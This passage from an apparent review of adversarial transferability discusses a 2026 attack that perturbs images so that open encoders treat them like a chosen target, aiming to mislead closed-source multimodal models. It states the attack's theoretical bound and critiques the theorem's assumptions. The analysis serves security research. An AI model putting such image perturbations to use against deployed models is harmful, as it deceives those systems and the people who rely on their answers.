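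The account has also reached attacks on multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, alter a picture so that several open image encoders represent it like a chosen target picture. The attack matches parts of the two pictures with each other, and a theorem compares this with matching every part equally to every other. Under its assumptions, one step of length scale $\alpha$ with the better matching brings the target model closer to the attacker's goal by an extra amount of at least

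$$\alpha\lambda\kappa-L\alpha^2D^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight the attack gives to matching parts, $\kappa$ is the advantage in alignment with the target's gradient, $L$ bounds how fast that gradient can change, and $D$ bounds the size of the update. Alignment helps in proportion to the step size, and roughness hurts in proportion to the step size squared, as in the Taylor expansion behind the two-factor account. The theorem uses the same reasoning as that account but does not test it. $L$ describes the target's roughness, not the surrogate's. The theorem also assumes that correct matches align with the target's gradient, and it covers a single ordinary gradient step, while the attack takes 300.

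Zimmer and Karame came closer to a test by measuring both factors, but they varied the target's training instead of the surrogate's. Their results are consistent with the explanation but don't show whether a formula fitted to one group's surrogates would work for another group's.
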